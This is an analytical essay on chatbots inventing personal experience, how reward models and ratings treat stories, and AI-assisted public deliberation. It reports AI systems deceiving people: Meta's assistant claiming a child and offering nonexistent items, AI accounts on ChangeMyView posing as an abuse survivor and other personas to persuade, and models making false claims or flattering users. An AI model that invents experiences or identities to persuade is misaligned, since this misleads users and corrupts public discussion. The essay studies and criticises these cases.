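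A true story can mislead in another way if the chatbot picks it to push the user towards one side. Many people have had terrible nights in shelters, and a chatbot could just as easily have quoted one of them. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, listed "selective emphasis" among the ways an assistant might steer people.

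Or the chatbot could make up a case and label it as invented: "Imagine a man who loses his job in December and his flat in January. The next shelter is thirty miles away, and his only job interview is here." This is honest, because nobody will take the man for a real person. The case isn't evidence that anyone is in his position, but it helps the user see what the town should find out. It is just as easy to imagine a neighbour who is afraid to walk past the shelter at night.

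Finally, the chatbot could ask, "Have you, or has anyone you know, stayed at the shelter, worked there or lived nearby?" The question adds no information by itself, but it may prompt a user with relevant experience to describe it and perhaps take it to the public meeting. A user with no connection to the shelter will probably find the question a waste of time unless the chatbot also discusses costs and alternatives.

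The last column of the table is a guess, based on Jigsaw's definition, at how its classifier would score each answer for personal story.

| Answer | Honest? | What it adds | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented memory | No | No evidence, and possibly a false belief | High |
| Orwell's account, with its source | Yes, if accurate | One real experience that the user can check | Fairly high, especially if it quotes Orwell's "I" |
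| Imagined man, labelled as such | Yes | A possibility to investigate | Middling |
| Question to the user | Yes | A chance of hearing real testimony | Low |

The dishonest answer probably gets the highest score, and the one most likely to produce real testimony gets the lowest. Reversing the score doesn't help. Suppose a developer wants Orwell's account to rank above a plain answer without a story, and the invented memory to rank below it. If both stories score higher than the plain answer, rewarding the score puts both above it, and penalising the score puts both below it.

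A better classifier wouldn't fully solve this problem. A man who had spent eleven nights in a shelter could post the chatbot's invented memory word for word, and it would be true. Any score that depends only on the words, including Cheng and colleagues' measure of human-like tone, must be the same for both.

### Meta's imaginary child

In April 2024 the Associated Press reported that Meta's AI assistant had joined a conversation in a private Facebook group for mothers in Manhattan. Someone had asked about schools for a child who was both gifted and disabled. The assistant replied that it had a child like that too, and recommended a school. When members challenged it, it apologised and said it was a language model, with no experiences or children.

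In another group, where people give away things they don't need, the assistant offered items that didn't exist. DeVrio and colleagues quote its offer of an "almost-new portable air conditioning unit that I never ended up using". According to Facebook's help page at the time, the assistant would answer a group post if someone tagged it, or if the post asked a question and nobody had replied within an hour.

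The assistant's replies appeared under its own name, so readers had good reason to doubt them, but the mother still didn't get the experience of other parents that she had asked for. People usually answer a question like hers by starting with their own child, and a model that has learned from such answers will tend to do the same. It would have done better to point her to published accounts by parents, or not to reply. The hour's delay also meant that the assistant replied when no human had yet offered any experience, which is when an invented one is most likely to be the only one offered.

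### The Zurich experiment

Readers of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView had no such warning. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there from accounts that looked like ordinary users. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told the moderators only afterwards.

According to the moderators, the accounts posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. The models had none of these identities, and the accompanying experiences were fictional.

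The researchers assigned posts at random to three kinds of AI reply. The first was based only on the post. The second was also tailored to the poster's age, gender, politics and other characteristics, which another model had guessed from the poster's Reddit history. The third came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had already changed people's minds on the forum. According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), about 17% of the ordinary replies earned a delta for changing the poster's mind, compared with 18% of the tailored replies, 9% of those from the specially trained model and about 3% of human comments.

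These figures are weak evidence about the effect of invented experience. The researchers didn't randomly decide which comments would contain a personal claim, so nobody can tell whether the fake survivor's story was more persuasive than the same argument without it. The comparison with people is also loose because, although the AI replies competed with human ones in the same threads, the human figure covers everyone who comments on the forum, including people who write one careless line. Someone with a strong argument and plenty of time might do much better than 3%.

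The main objection was ethical. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and some may have told a supposed rape survivor about their own abuse. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to tailored arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission again. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without deceiving any users. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

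The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the public needed to know what malicious users could do. The first point is correct, but it doesn't explain why the personas had to include a rape survivor. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish.

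The invented testimony also harmed the forum in ways that don't depend on consent. Sanders wanted testimony to put missing voices on the public record. An invented Black opponent of Black Lives Matter falsifies that record, because readers may think they have learned something about what Black people believe. Real survivors who comment on the forum will also face more suspicion, which is most harmful to the speakers Young worried about, whose listeners give them too little credit.

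### Are stories what makes an AI persuasive?

An AI may not need stories to win arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared several persuasion strategies in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured how much people's agreement with a position shifted, compared with people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

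In part of the study, the models received one of several instructions on how to persuade: use storytelling, appeal to the person's moral values, ask about the person's views before arguing, or give as many facts and as much evidence as possible. The instruction to give facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by about 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, about 27% more than the 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be persuasive. In general, the more checkable claims a conversation contained, the more it persuaded.

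This weakens the argument that a model should invent experience because nothing else will hold people's attention. It doesn't show that stories fail to persuade, since a model can tell a story and still give facts, and the storytelling instruction wasn't designed to test claims about a model's own life. Kubin and colleagues' results in favour of personal experience don't restore the argument for inventing it, because they concern human speakers, and they are about respect rather than opinion change.

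When the researchers told models to pack in information, the models also made more false claims. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A false statistic about the shelter is no better than a false memory of staying there, though people in the town can at least look up the statistic.

### Testing for an invented past

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tests how often chatbots present themselves as human-like. The test, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, covers 14 behaviours. One is claiming a personal history, such as childhood memories, life events or a physical location. Others include claiming to have a body, expressing emotions and showing empathy.

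In the sample dialogue, a user who gets anxious at parties asks how the chatbot deals with uncomfortable situations. The chatbot replies that it has "found it helpful to take some deep breaths" and sometimes steps outside for a few minutes. The advice is sensible, but the chatbot has never had the experience it describes.

The researchers wrote 120 short questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight situations, including planning a trip and coping with burnout. A language model then played the user for five turns of conversation. Repeating this with four models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large) produced 19,200 replies. Three models, including the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged whether each reply showed each behaviour, and the researchers counted it if at least two agreed. (They counted first-person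 pronouns directly.)

All four models behaved similarly, mostly building a relationship with the user, such as by affirming the user's feelings, and often using "I". Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers' training may suppress references to a family or childhood while encouraging friendliness. That would help explain how the models in *PRISM-X* could become more relationship-seeking without necessarily telling more stories about themselves. The test used questions designed to draw out human-like replies, so it can't show how often people meet an invented past in ordinary use.

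For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. A model that had shown one human-like behaviour was also more likely to show another in its next reply. A developer who tests only a model's answer to a single question about a shelter could therefore miss an invented memory that appears three messages later, after the user has talked about losing their home.

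To check whether these behaviours also affect real people, the researchers had 1,101 participants talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini instructed to be either very human-like or much less so. On average, participants rated the very human-like version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the other version 3.25. Because the instructions changed many behaviours at once, we can't tell how much of the difference came from claims to have a past.

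The test's wording may be its most useful feature for the dispute about stories, because the judging models had to decide whether the writer of a reply claimed to have a personal history *themselves* and ignore statements about anyone else. That would separate the invented memory of the shelter from Orwell's account and the imagined man, which Jigsaw's definition can't reliably do. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using their judges to label preference data. Using them on PRISM could show how many of the answers that scored high for personal story contained an invented experience. But the judges take each claim at face value, so they would also flag a memory that the user had asked the model to make up.

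### What developers now require

DeVrio and colleagues describe four rules that Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2022, under which a chatbot should not claim to have a body, to have relationships, to have opinions or emotions, or to be human. The first two would have ruled out the claims about the breathing exercises and the child in Manhattan.

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to avoid even white lies. This honesty standard applies to sincere assertions, meaning claims that something is true. Role-play, brainstorming and persuasive essays that a user has asked for don't count, because both sides know that Claude isn't speaking for itself. Claude should also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, though a user can set up a game in which it plays a human and stays in character.

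OpenAI published its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It reorganised the document around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model that invents a story about losing a job fails this standard. The standard calls for accurate first-person statements, such as a report of which web pages the model opened. OpenAI had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

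In the October 2025 version, under the heading "Do not lie", OpenAI ruled out white lies but let the assistant answer "how are you?" naturally, as long as this was unlikely to make anyone think it was human. In one example, a user felt sad and asked how the assistant was doing. OpenAI marked a reply that said "Me too" and complained about cosmic rays as a violation, because the assistant would be pretending to have feelings. It also rejected a flat statement that the assistant was a language model without feelings as unnatural and unempathetic. PRISM's participants had also marked down such disclaimers.

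OpenAI's preferred replies show that a model can be warm without inventing a personal past. When a teenager complained about being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late, the approved answer was that "many people have their own 'unfair grounding' story". This tells the teenager that others have had similar experiences, without claiming that the model has.

OpenAI has since retired much of its detailed style guidance, probably including examples like these. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions philosophically and practically similar. Users can still explicitly override the principles that OpenAI places at user level, which in the 2025 version included the ban on lying. That version also let a model invent government statistics for a satirical article, because the user didn't expect them to be true.

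Under both companies' approaches, then, a chatbot shouldn't answer a plain question about the shelter with a memory of staying there. It could write the same words if the user asked it to play a former resident, perhaps to practise for the public meeting. The personal-story score would be the same, but the user would know that the resident was fictional.

These rules describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec is partly a target and doesn't claim that the company's models already follow it perfectly.

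Even a model that followed the rules could deceive people, because the person who asks for an invented memory may not be the one who reads it. The user can paste the fictional resident's story into a local forum as if it were true. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI told its models not to mislead third parties by default, but an explicit instruction could override this. OpenAI relied on its usage policies to deal with people who misled others with the output. On ChangeMyView, the researchers gave the instructions and the forum's members read the comments. The researchers even told the model that those members had given informed consent.

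## Is a reward model anything like a deliberative body?

A chatbot has no personal experiences to recount, but someone could argue that developers should judge its answers by the rules of good public discussion. Raters compare answers, and the reward model turns their verdicts into a standard, much as a council might settle its rules for public meetings. If Young was right that meetings undervalue stories, developers ought to correct the same fault in reward models. Whether this follows depends on how closely a group of raters resembles a deliberative body.

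### Judging without discussing

PRISM's participants scored answers alone, and nobody could ask them to justify giving an anecdote a 20. A councillor who dismisses the cleaner's story, by contrast, may have to answer her, or at least vote against her in public. Young expected stories to have most of their effect through what listeners said and did next, so low ratings can't show that stories add nothing to a discussion. They also don't show that the raters wronged anybody by refusing to listen.

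Developers' quality checks make a reward model even less like a deliberative body. Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers may compare a rater's judgments with labels they wrote themselves, or measure how often raters agree with one another. A rater who scores answers about shelters unusually because she once slept in one would look careless by either test, though that experience would make her the person to hear from in a deliberation.

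Deliberation may also change what people want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticise most work on training AI for treating preferences as fixed, despite plenty of evidence that people partly construct them when asked. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the odds were identical. A PRISM participant who marked down an anecdote might have rated it higher after another rater explained what they had learned from it, or lower after hearing that the machine had made it up. So the ratings aren't a considered judgement against stories, but it would be wishful to assume that discussion would have produced one in favour.

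The reward model outputs one number and discards the reasons behind it. In Young's terms this is aggregation, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it the same way for cases where raters disagree. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a proof that standard Bradley–Terry training implicitly applies a voting rule called the Borda count, so the number isn't a neutral average. Under the Borda count, an option gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

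Suppose five raters compare three answers about the shelter equally often: a plain one, one with a story, and one that asks the user a question. Three raters prefer the plain answer, then the story, then the question. The other two prefer the story, then the question, then the plain answer. The story wins 7 comparisons, the plain answer 6 and the question 2, so the story ranks first even though three of the five raters prefer the plain answer to it. Without the question, the plain answer would have won by 3 to 2. Whether a reward model favours stories can thus depend on which other answers were in the data. Raters never see this result, so they can't object to it as people at a meeting could.

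Much of the case for stories was about fairness to the person speaking, and a chatbot's anecdote doesn't give anyone a fairer hearing. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes the nearest thing to an exception, a tool that transcribes a discussion and generates contributions on behalf of absent groups. Fulay and Roy tried it in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Participants and facilitators said it raised points they hadn't considered, but they also found some of its contributions too general and worried about relying on AI to understand other people. Such a tool may improve a discussion, but the absent people still don't take part, and an assembly that believes it has covered their views has less reason to invite them.

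Gutmann and Thompson demand reasons because laws need to be justified to the people who lose the vote. A chatbot's answer about the shelter binds nobody, and a user who finds it unhelpful can ignore it. This removes the main reason for holding the answer to a deliberative standard, whether Habermas's or Young's. The choice of reward model still needs justifying, because it affects every user and none of them can vote on it. Wichers's essay *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* treats this lack of a say as the basic difference between algorithms and democratic institutions, since the losing side of an algorithm "has no standing".

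The last difference is scale. The systemic view of deliberation relied on variety among newspapers, protests and councils, which each allowed different kinds of speech. A reward model can apply one standard to homework, grief and politics in millions of private conversations. That makes rewarded storytelling riskier than storytelling at a meeting, where someone else present may know that a story is false. Any unfairness in how the standard treats *users* would also be repeated far more often than a biased chair could repeat it.

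### What remains of the analogy

A reward model does influence which forms of speech count as good, which is what Young criticized public meetings for doing. How much say raters should have over this depends on what developers are asking them to provide, and Coyne distinguishes three possibilities.

- Raters may extend the developers' own judgment to cases that the developers have no time to consider. If so, developers can overrule them about stories whenever they like.
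- Raters may supply evidence. A representative sample is good evidence of whether the public finds anecdotes irritating, but not of whether an anecdote is true.
- Raters may hold some authority, as a sort of "mini-legislature" whose verdict gives developers a reason to comply even if they disagree.

The last of these comes closest to a deliberative body. Coyne thinks it requires a random or representative group of raters and a developer who has agreed to be guided by them. PRISM's researchers were collecting data and did not hand over a decision to the participants. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies sortition, or selection by lot, to preference training. This could make the raters more representative, but if they never speak to each other, their preferences are still only being counted.

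Coyne's main advice is to split a rating into separate questions and decide what role the raters have in each. This suits stories well. Whether an invented memory is honest isn't a matter of taste, so a developer needn't put it to a vote, but the public is the right authority on whether people like a chatty tone. A single choice between two answers mixes these questions together.

The analogy is more worrying when people talk to chatbots in stories. Suppose the cleaner describes her walk home and asks a chatbot whether she should object to the cuts. A good reply would probably mention the missing bus, the road and her injury. But a reward model that has learned to penalise anecdotes may also penalise a passage that repeats her story, since it looks much like any other anecdote. Training would then push the chatbot towards general paragraphs about council budgets, although no rater had asked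 it to ignore anybody's experience.

This is a conjecture, because Kyrychenko and colleagues measured stories in answers and didn't test how well the answers dealt with stories in prompts. A developer could easily check this by writing several hundred concerns twice, once as a personal story and once as an impersonal claim containing the same facts, and seeing whether the chatbot deals with those facts equally carefully. To test the reward model, the developer could use it to score replies of equal length with and without the person's details.

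There is some evidence of unequal treatment in a related task, summarising public comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models' summaries tend to under-represent minority positions. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, warns that summarising systems often learn from news articles and government reports, so they may misread or overlook informal comments and favour people with more formal education. A city council that used such a system would build internal exclusion into the way it handles residents' messages.

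A developer might reward two separate things, telling stories and taking people's stories seriously. Young's and Sanders's arguments apply mainly to how listeners behave, and a chatbot hears grievances far more often than it voices them. It could help the cleaner without telling a story of its own. For example, it could ask how often the late bus fails to arrive and suggest finding out how many other passengers are in her position.

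A reply can take a story seriously without agreeing with its teller. Sharoff notes that training on preferred answers partly causes sycophancy, the tendency of language models to support whatever view the user holds. Someone who says that one terrible night proves the shelter should close needs a reply that accepts that the night happened but questions the conclusion. Raters may not like that reply, so a developer who wants models to give it can't rely on ratings alone.

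### Public votes on a chatbot's rules

One way to bring training closer to deliberation is to ask the public for principles instead of ratings. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to do this by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. They built on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges which of two answers better fits a written principle, and those judgments serve as preference data. Anthropic's staff had normally chosen the principles.

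The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and asked them to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates and any statements that were nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275.

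Polis divided the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other would support a statement, it scores 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set that cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own. Multiplying the two groups' support protects the smaller group, because a statement it firmly rejects will fail however popular it is with everyone else. It also removes anything the groups really disagree about. For example, a statement putting the common good first dropped out, as did one putting individual liberty first.

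The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that". Anthropic (2023) published the resulting 75 principles, which overlapped by about half with the company's own and put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on them did as well at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

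This improves on a pile of ratings in one respect, because a principle is a reason that an institution can publish and that anyone can read and object to. But participants voted on each other's statements without discussing them, so the process was more like a well-designed referendum than a meeting. Technical choices also mattered a great deal. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, reports that the training of early versions put too much weight on harmlessness, so they answered "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses, a behaviour no member of the public had voted for.

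The process left almost no room for testimony. The organisers asked for rules, so a blind participant whom a chatbot had failed could write that AI should be accessible, but had nowhere to explain what had gone wrong. The principle on disability may well have come from such an experience, but readers cannot tell, and a developer applying it to a new case has only its wording as a guide.

The organisers also admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI or read about it, because participants in unscreened pilots had been confused. One pilot contribution was a ramble about having "a chance at the top", which is very hard to read as testimony. But the screening also excluded people who knew nothing about chatbots, some of whom chatbots will affect anyway. For communities like these, Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching beforehand and more time for deliberation.

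Anthropic (2026) later surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Job losses were the most common fear in every state, shared by 64% of respondents. That finding is useful, but the company can learn little from a poll about what losing a job to AI is like.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that uses a reward model in group discussions. It acts like a mediator who meets each side in private and then proposes something everyone might accept.

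Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote an opinion, averaging 65 words. A language model then drafted many group statements, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose which drafts the members would see. The members ranked these drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system produced revised statements for another round of ranking.

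Unlike the kind that trains a chatbot, this reward model makes a separate prediction for each person, which preserves disagreement until the vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up discussion of the system, calls the procedure a simulated election. The real voters can then reject the result, which PRISM's raters could not do.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, a member of each group acted as a human mediator and wrote a competing statement, with some training and the promise of a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers allowed for length. The human mediators weren't professionals and had no round of criticism to learn from, so the result doesn't mean the system would beat a skilled facilitator.

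Groups also moved closer to agreement. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentage on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. The score rose by about eight points after discussion through the machine, and didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. When the human mediator's statement won, groups seem to have converged similarly, which suggests the mediation mattered more than the AI.

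Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. This rose to 0.36 after the criticisms, but opinions still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The researchers repeated the exercise with a representative sample of 200 people in an online citizens' assembly and again found that groups converged. They left out the expert evidence that such assemblies usually hear.

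Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* makes the fullest case against calling any of this deliberation. Participants act at only four points, twice to write and twice to rank, and they never argue with one another. The system treats people's preferences as formed outside the process, and it needs an agreed statement at the end, whereas Habermas accepted that a discussion might end without agreement. The complaint about preferences seems overstated, since participants' views did shift, although nobody had to defend an opinion to someone who disagreed. In response to the complaint about agreement, Tessler and colleagues say that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is possible, but a system that selects for endorsement will tend to drop whatever makes most of the group uncomfortable.

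A minority's contribution is often an account of an uncomfortable experience. Suppose the cleaner and four car owners used the system to discuss route 14. She could just about describe her walk home in 65 words. Her neighbours can't truthfully endorse "a van hit my arm", so the group statement would probably say that late buses matter to people who work in the evening. Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight the statements gave to each side's position, but not whether they included anyone's experience. Their data are public, so somebody could check how many of the personal stories in the opinions also appear in the statements.

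Bakker and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier version of the system in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans with Diverse Preferences*. When they secretly left some members' opinions out while generating a statement, those members were more likely to dissent from it. Individual contributions therefore make a difference, but this may be because the statement reflects people's positions and not their stories.

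Even if the stories survived, nobody would meet the person who told them. A critique in Communications of the ACM objects that the study didn't measure respect, trust or empathy between participants. Respect is the best-supported benefit of personal stories, and a listener is unlikely to gain respect for a neighbour whose words have been merged into a group statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* concedes that this private form of mediation largely lacks trust, empathy and reciprocity. It also warns that the reward model may misjudge people who write non-standard English or struggle to express their views, much the same people Young was worried about.

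Proposals for larger versions could make the problem worse. The same follow-up describes a hypothetical case with 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables, where the system would find common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally across all the clusters. The cleaner's experience would have to get through three rounds of summary. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take up so much human attention. A representative could pass on the cleaner's story only if she had already told it, and the councillors would hear it from an AI that wasn't there.

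*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a design meant to protect individual contributions. Software would trace each clause of a group statement back to the people who influenced it, partly by removing a contribution and seeing how the clause changes. It would also penalise statements that leave out important criticisms, and participants such as the cleaner could challenge a clause that misrepresented them. However, the proposed measure of omission relies on similarity of meaning, so a sentence about evening workers might count as representing her story even if it left out the van and the lost wages. The design is also still a blueprint and needs testing.

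### Turning stories into arguments

Sharoff suggests using language models more directly, to turn emotional or personal stories into structured arguments. Forums often favour formal reasoning, so the conversion would make people's experience "legible in institutional contexts". The cleaner's account, for example, might become: "Ending late services on route 14 would leave evening workers without a safe way home, since the alternative route has no pavement. The council should keep the service or provide a substitute."

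Councillors who skim past anecdotes might read that. It connects her case to a general principle, as Gutmann and Thompson wanted, and includes a specific request, which addresses one of Miller's complaints. A resident of Losheng who had spoken at a planning meeting without success might have welcomed the help. People with money already hire lawyers to do much the same.

The objection is that this restores the norm Young attacked. The council keeps its idea of what a proper contribution sounds like, and the cleaner still has to meet it, now with software. Lupia and Norton describe an ideal in which people can talk about their lives without filtering them to suit existing imbalances of power, and everyone else has an obligation to listen. Automatic conversion releases the listeners from that obligation, and it may even make things harder for people who keep speaking in their own way, because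 a council that receives a hundred tidy arguments will have less patience with the one person who rambles.

Conversion can also change what someone said. The tidy version turns the cleaner's account of herself into a claim about "evening workers" in general, which she never made and the council can't check from her account. Conversion is a more serious problem when a wrong has no name yet. Carmita Wood could give officials only "personal reasons" for leaving her job, and a language model trained on the official documents of the 1970s might well have suggested the same phrase. Software that reduced each woman's story to a familiar category could have hidden what the stories had in common.

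This doesn't rule out helping someone who wants help. If she asks for an argument, checks it, and the council receives her own account alongside it, she loses nothing and the council may be more likely to listen to her. The harm comes when an institution converts every submission into an argument before anyone reads it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes a gentler alternative, an AI coach that asks people questions to help them clarify their own views, although a coach that builds rapport with someone can also manipulate them.

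Institutions can also do the translating. Sharoff describes iDem, a European project which found that 92% to 96% of the sentences it examined from European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying for readers such as migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. Institutions that write like this could begin by simplifying their own prose, which would put the burden on the side with more power.

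Some researchers have tried to keep stories as stories. Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, worked with an American school district of about 50,000 students that was redrawing its zones. From survey answers and recorded meetings they took 2,480 personal stories and experiences. Language models grouped these by theme and combined several at a time into 124 first-person narratives, with citations to the original comments, and people reviewed the results before the district published them. (Most of the researchers worked for the district as staff or consultants.)

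In a controlled experiment, narratives based mainly on experiences drew more respect and trust than those based mainly on opinions, but they didn't change people's positions on diversity in education. The result matches Kubin and colleagues' finding about respect, and suggests that some of the benefit remains even when a machine writes the narrative.

But each first-person narrator is a composite of several real people. The events may all be real, yet a reader could easily believe that one parent had been through all of them. The citations are meant to prevent this, but only 12% of the public website's users interacted with them.
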